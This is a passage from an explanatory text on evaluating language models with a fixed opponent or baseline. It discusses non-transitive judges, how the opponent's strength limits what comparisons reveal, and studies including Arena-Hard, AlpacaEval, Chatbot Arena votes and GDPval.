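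Using one fixed opponent reduces the number of comparisons, but it relies on preferences being transitive. If A beats the opponent and the opponent beats B, the benchmark ranks A above B without comparing them directly. However, a judge who prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of three criteria can prefer A to the opponent, the opponent to B, and B to A.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Useful advice |
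|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B, B to C, and C to A. If A is the fixed opponent, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B even though the judge prefers B to C. Using B or C as the opponent causes the same kind of mistake, because no ranking of the three models can match all of the judge's preferences.

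### Why a very strong opponent wastes comparisons

An opponent can also be uninformative even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose there are no ties, and the opponent beats a share p of the models on some prompt. If two models are picked at random, the chance that one beats the opponent and the other loses to it is 2p(1 − p), so the prompt separates that share of the pairs. In every other pair, both models win or both lose, so the prompt gives no reason to rank one above the other.

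| Share of models the opponent beats | Share of pairs separated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% or 30% | 42% |
| 90% or 10% | 18% |
| 95% or 5% | 9.5% |

A fixed opponent can separate at most about half of the pairs of other models, which happens when it beats half of those models. This is still efficient if the judge is consistent. With 22 models, 21 comparisons against the opponent can separate up to 110 of the 210 pairs among the other 21, whereas comparing those pairs directly would take 210 comparisons.

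The Bradley-Terry model gives a similar result for win rates. Two models whose scores are one point apart win 62% and 38% of the time against an opponent halfway between them. Against an opponent three points above that midpoint, they win 8% and 3% of the time. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 5, and an evaluator needs about six times as many prompts to detect it.

### Twenty-two opponents and five judges

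Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the opponent matters by using each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five language models judged every pair on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking from each opponent with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Round robin | Average of the 22 opponents | Worst opponent | Best opponent |
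|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 (o3) | 0.581 (Qwen3 32B) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 (o3) | 0.590 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 (o3) | 0.495 (Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 (o3) | 0.505 (QwQ 32B) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 (o3) | 0.419 (Qwen3 235B) |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking with o3 as the opponent ordered 34% of model pairs differently from the human ranking, compared with 21% for the ranking with Qwen3 32B as the opponent. These figures come from the paper's full list of opponents. Its summary table gives a narrower range for the same judge, from 0.371 to 0.562.

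The best opponents look better than the round robin, but some were probably lucky, since the researchers could only identify the best of 22 after seeing the results. The poor result for o3 as an opponent is more convincing. It was the strongest model in DeepSeek-V3's round robin but the worst opponent for all five judges, although they all read the same answers.

The average single-opponent ranking agreed with people almost as well as the round robin did, at about a tenth of the cost. But choosing o3 as the opponent reduced agreement as much as choosing a poor judge. Agreement differed by 0.181 between the best and worst judges in the round robin, and by 0.162 to 0.295 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge.

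o3 works poorly as the fixed opponent mostly because it wins so often. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A strong opponent may also lose mainly on certain kinds of prompt, and the ranking would then depend on how well the other models handle those prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two models if they get different verdicts against the opponent. Counting each pair of models on each prompt as one case, 45.5% of cases were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61.1% with o3 Mini. These shares can exceed one half because the judge also recorded whether each win or loss was slight or clear, so two models that both lost could still get different verdicts. But the researchers dropped these margins before calculating the rankings, so the rankings used less information than the shares suggest.

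A benchmark needs more prompts when fewer of them are informative. Suppose the better of two models gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, needs 617 informative prompts. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative opponent and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few to detect a 55% share this reliably but enough for a 60% share, where at most 341 are needed.

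A statistical test that uses the margins needs fewer prompts, 930 instead of 1,143 with an opponent of average informativeness. But asking judges for margins can make the rankings match human preferences less closely. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models by comparing them with an early GPT-4. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 if it only picked a winner and 0.89 if it used a five-point scale. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also did worse as judges with the five-point scale.

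Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mid-strength opponent and testing it on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative opponents. For three or fewer models, they recommend comparing the models directly with each other, because comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside opponent.

The evidence against weak opponents is less consistent than the evidence against o3. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was a poor opponent when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. But with either GPT-OSS judge, using Maverick as the opponent gave a ranking closer to the round robin's than the average opponent did. On AlpacaEval, the old and weak Falcon 40B was by far the worst of 11 opponents. Which models count as middling also depends on which are competing, so a good opponent this year may be too weak for next year's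 models.

### Judges that contradict themselves

The calculation of 2p(1 − p) assumes consistent judgments. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested that assumption on AlpacaEval's prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They chose four sets of three models and looked for contradictory preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were contradictory on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the models being compared, and most often when all three were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% whichever models it judged. Much of this came from favouring an answer because of its position. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Some contradictions remained even when swapping the order did not change GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, so it may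 have used different criteria for different pairs, like the judge in the bread example.

These contradictions mostly cancelled out over many prompts. When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over the whole benchmark, with each pair shown in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. If the rates were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

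Small inconsistencies like this can reorder models that are close together. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent, only 20% of the models had the same rank in every list. Between any two lists, 61% kept their rank on average. This measure is strict, because a model that moves from first place to fifth also changes the rank of the four models it passes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a less strict measure that compares the order of pairs. With DeepSeek-V3, the average opponent ordered only about 5% of pairs differently from the round robin, and even o3 changed only 9%.

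A round robin improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers improved it far more. Kendall's tau was 0.632 with AlpacaEval's usual opponent and 0.684 with a round robin. Correcting for length while keeping the usual opponent raised it to 0.821, and making both changes raised it to 0.863. A developer who can make only one of these changes should therefore correct for length.

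A new model can also be compared with several opponents, rather than one or all of them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues choose opponents close to the model's estimated strength and update the estimate after each match. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes five opponents instead of 19 and gives almost the same ranking as a round robin.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge's contradictions are a poor guide to its quality, because they occur mainly between texts that are nearly equal. Six language models judged school reading passages and student essays that people had already rated. None produced a full cycle among three texts. Nearly all of their contradictions involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. This can happen when the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, but the difference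 between A and C is not.

A judge's consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted the accuracy of its ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The share of contradictory triples had a correlation of −0.61, which was not statistically significant but is not negligible either. With only 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Brocai and Becker also didn't use a single opponent. In a benchmark that does, a few odd verdicts about that opponent can affect every model's score.

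### A single opponent with human voters

The same loss of information can occur with people's votes. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, ranked 64 models using 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They first applied the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. Then they chose one common model at a time, kept only the votes that involved it, and ranked the others by their win rate against it.

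Agreement with the full ranking was low for all ten opponents tested. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.583 with Claude Instant 1 to 0.399 with the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval uses as its opponent.

Much of this could be noise. GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes of any opponent, but that was only 7,387, or fewer than 120 for each of the other models on average. Visitors also wrote their own prompts, so different models faced different questions. But GPT-4 Turbo gave the worst ranking despite having the most votes, so a shortage of votes can't explain why it did worse than the other opponents.

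GPT-4 Turbo, itself a top-quarter model, was also the best opponent for ranking models in that quarter. A developer who only wants to compare leading models could reasonably choose it, despite its low overall correlation. Opponents generally did best with models near their own level, as the Bradley-Terry example predicts.

The pattern was less clear with AlpacaEval's language-model judge. Xu, Gaur and colleagues tried 20 opponents and found that rankings based on the weakest group had the lowest overall correlation with Chatbot Arena but the smallest errors within each quarter of the models. They concluded that there was no clear rule for choosing an opponent.

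Their main concern is that high correlations over a wide range of models hide how poorly a benchmark ranks models that are close. The length-corrected AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.869 overall, but only 0.196 for pairs of models whose scores differed by less than two points. Recent papers typically report improvements of about that size. Gao and colleagues saw a similarly sharp drop with close models, even when they compared every model with every other, so changing the opponent won't solve the whole problem.

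Using several opponents may help if the developer can pay for the extra comparisons. WildBench, another benchmark, averages each model's results against a strong, a middling and a weak opponent. The average had a tau of 0.900, compared with 0.852 to 0.890 for each opponent alone, but using three opponents triples the cost. When Xu, Gaur and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several opponents, the ranking didn't consistently improve. Gao and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed number of judgments, adding prompts worked better than adding comparisons on each prompt.

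### Lost information is not distorted judgment

None of these experiments measures whether seeing the opponent's answer changes what a judge values. Even a rational judge's verdicts would provide less information about how models differ if the opponent nearly always won. More prompts can reduce the resulting noise, but they can't remove a distortion that affects every judgment in the same way. For example, loss aversion could lead judges to favour models that share the opponent's strengths, as it can when the baseline is a gold answer.

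When rankings change with the opponent in these studies, the cause could be noise, inconsistent criteria, a real shift in preferences or any mixture of these. Most of the judges were language models, which may react to an old score in the prompt, as an earlier section described. That doesn't show that they have human-like reference points. The Chatbot Arena votes can't isolate a psychological effect either, because the opponents differed in strength and faced different prompts.

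The experiment suggested in the previous section, with one accurate reference and one clear one, would also work with opponents. If the two opponents won equally often, a difference in how informative they are couldn't easily explain any change in which model wins when one opponent is swapped for the other.

### GDPval and the professional as opponent

OpenAI's GDPval, announced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), uses human work as the baseline. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain in *GDPval* that the full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, such as producing a legal document or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

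For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and any accompanying files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts every task three times, and three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

Hiding the labels prevents graders from giving the professional's work a high mark just because it is the reference, as listeners did with labelled human recordings. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style may have revealed some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. An expert who recognised one piece as AI-written could infer that the other came from a person.

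In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model. CoinGeek gives GPT-5's share as 38.8%. These figures count ties as successes for the model, so a model equal to the professional would score above 50%. If 20% of the comparisons were ties, for example, an equal model would score 60%, and a score of 47.6% would mean that the model won 27.6% and the professional 52.4%. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, counts only wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

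Presentation also seems to matter. According to The Decoder, Claude's win rate was 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files, but much lower for plain text. This may be because neat layouts impressed the graders, or because text tasks tend to come from different occupations. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-5 to check its work and layout carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

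Scores have since risen far above 50%. LLM Reference's *GDPval* page lists an official OpenAI score of 84.9%, recorded in April 2026. At that level, a professional's work is a less informative opponent, just as human reference translations became less informative once machines began to surpass them. If models beat the professional 84.9% of the time on average and there are no ties, the comparisons can separate at most about 26% of pairs of models, or the equivalent of 57 of the 220 tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting even a 60% advantage takes 153 informative prompts. Grading each task nine times reduces the noise in the verdicts but doesn't add tasks.

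The remaining losses are also hard to interpret. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and each grader independently picked the worse piece 18% of the time, they would agree about that often, and a model whose work was always better would still win only 82% of comparisons. Graders probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so such a model could win more than 82%. Some of the remaining losses may be grading errors, while others may be serious failures that a client would never accept. The win rate counts both the same way, and it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one.

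Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models would surpass the baseline and suggested replacing the professional with increasingly strong models. Reported results have already moved in that direction. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives scores from GDPval-AA instead of a win rate against professionals. GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses the same tasks but compares models with one another. Its scores are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

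On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1,866 points. The company fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so Claude's 266-point lead over it implies that Claude would beat it about 82% of the time. Fixing one model's rating only sets the scale's zero point, as with the reward models in the previous section, and doesn't mean that every model is compared directly with that one.

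These ratings can still separate models after all of them have surpassed the professional, but they can't show how far ahead of the professional any model is. An evaluator could measure that gap by rating the professional's work as another competitor. The strongest models would nearly always beat it, so the evaluator would estimate its rating mainly from comparisons with weaker models and would have to assume transitivity to compare it with the strongest.
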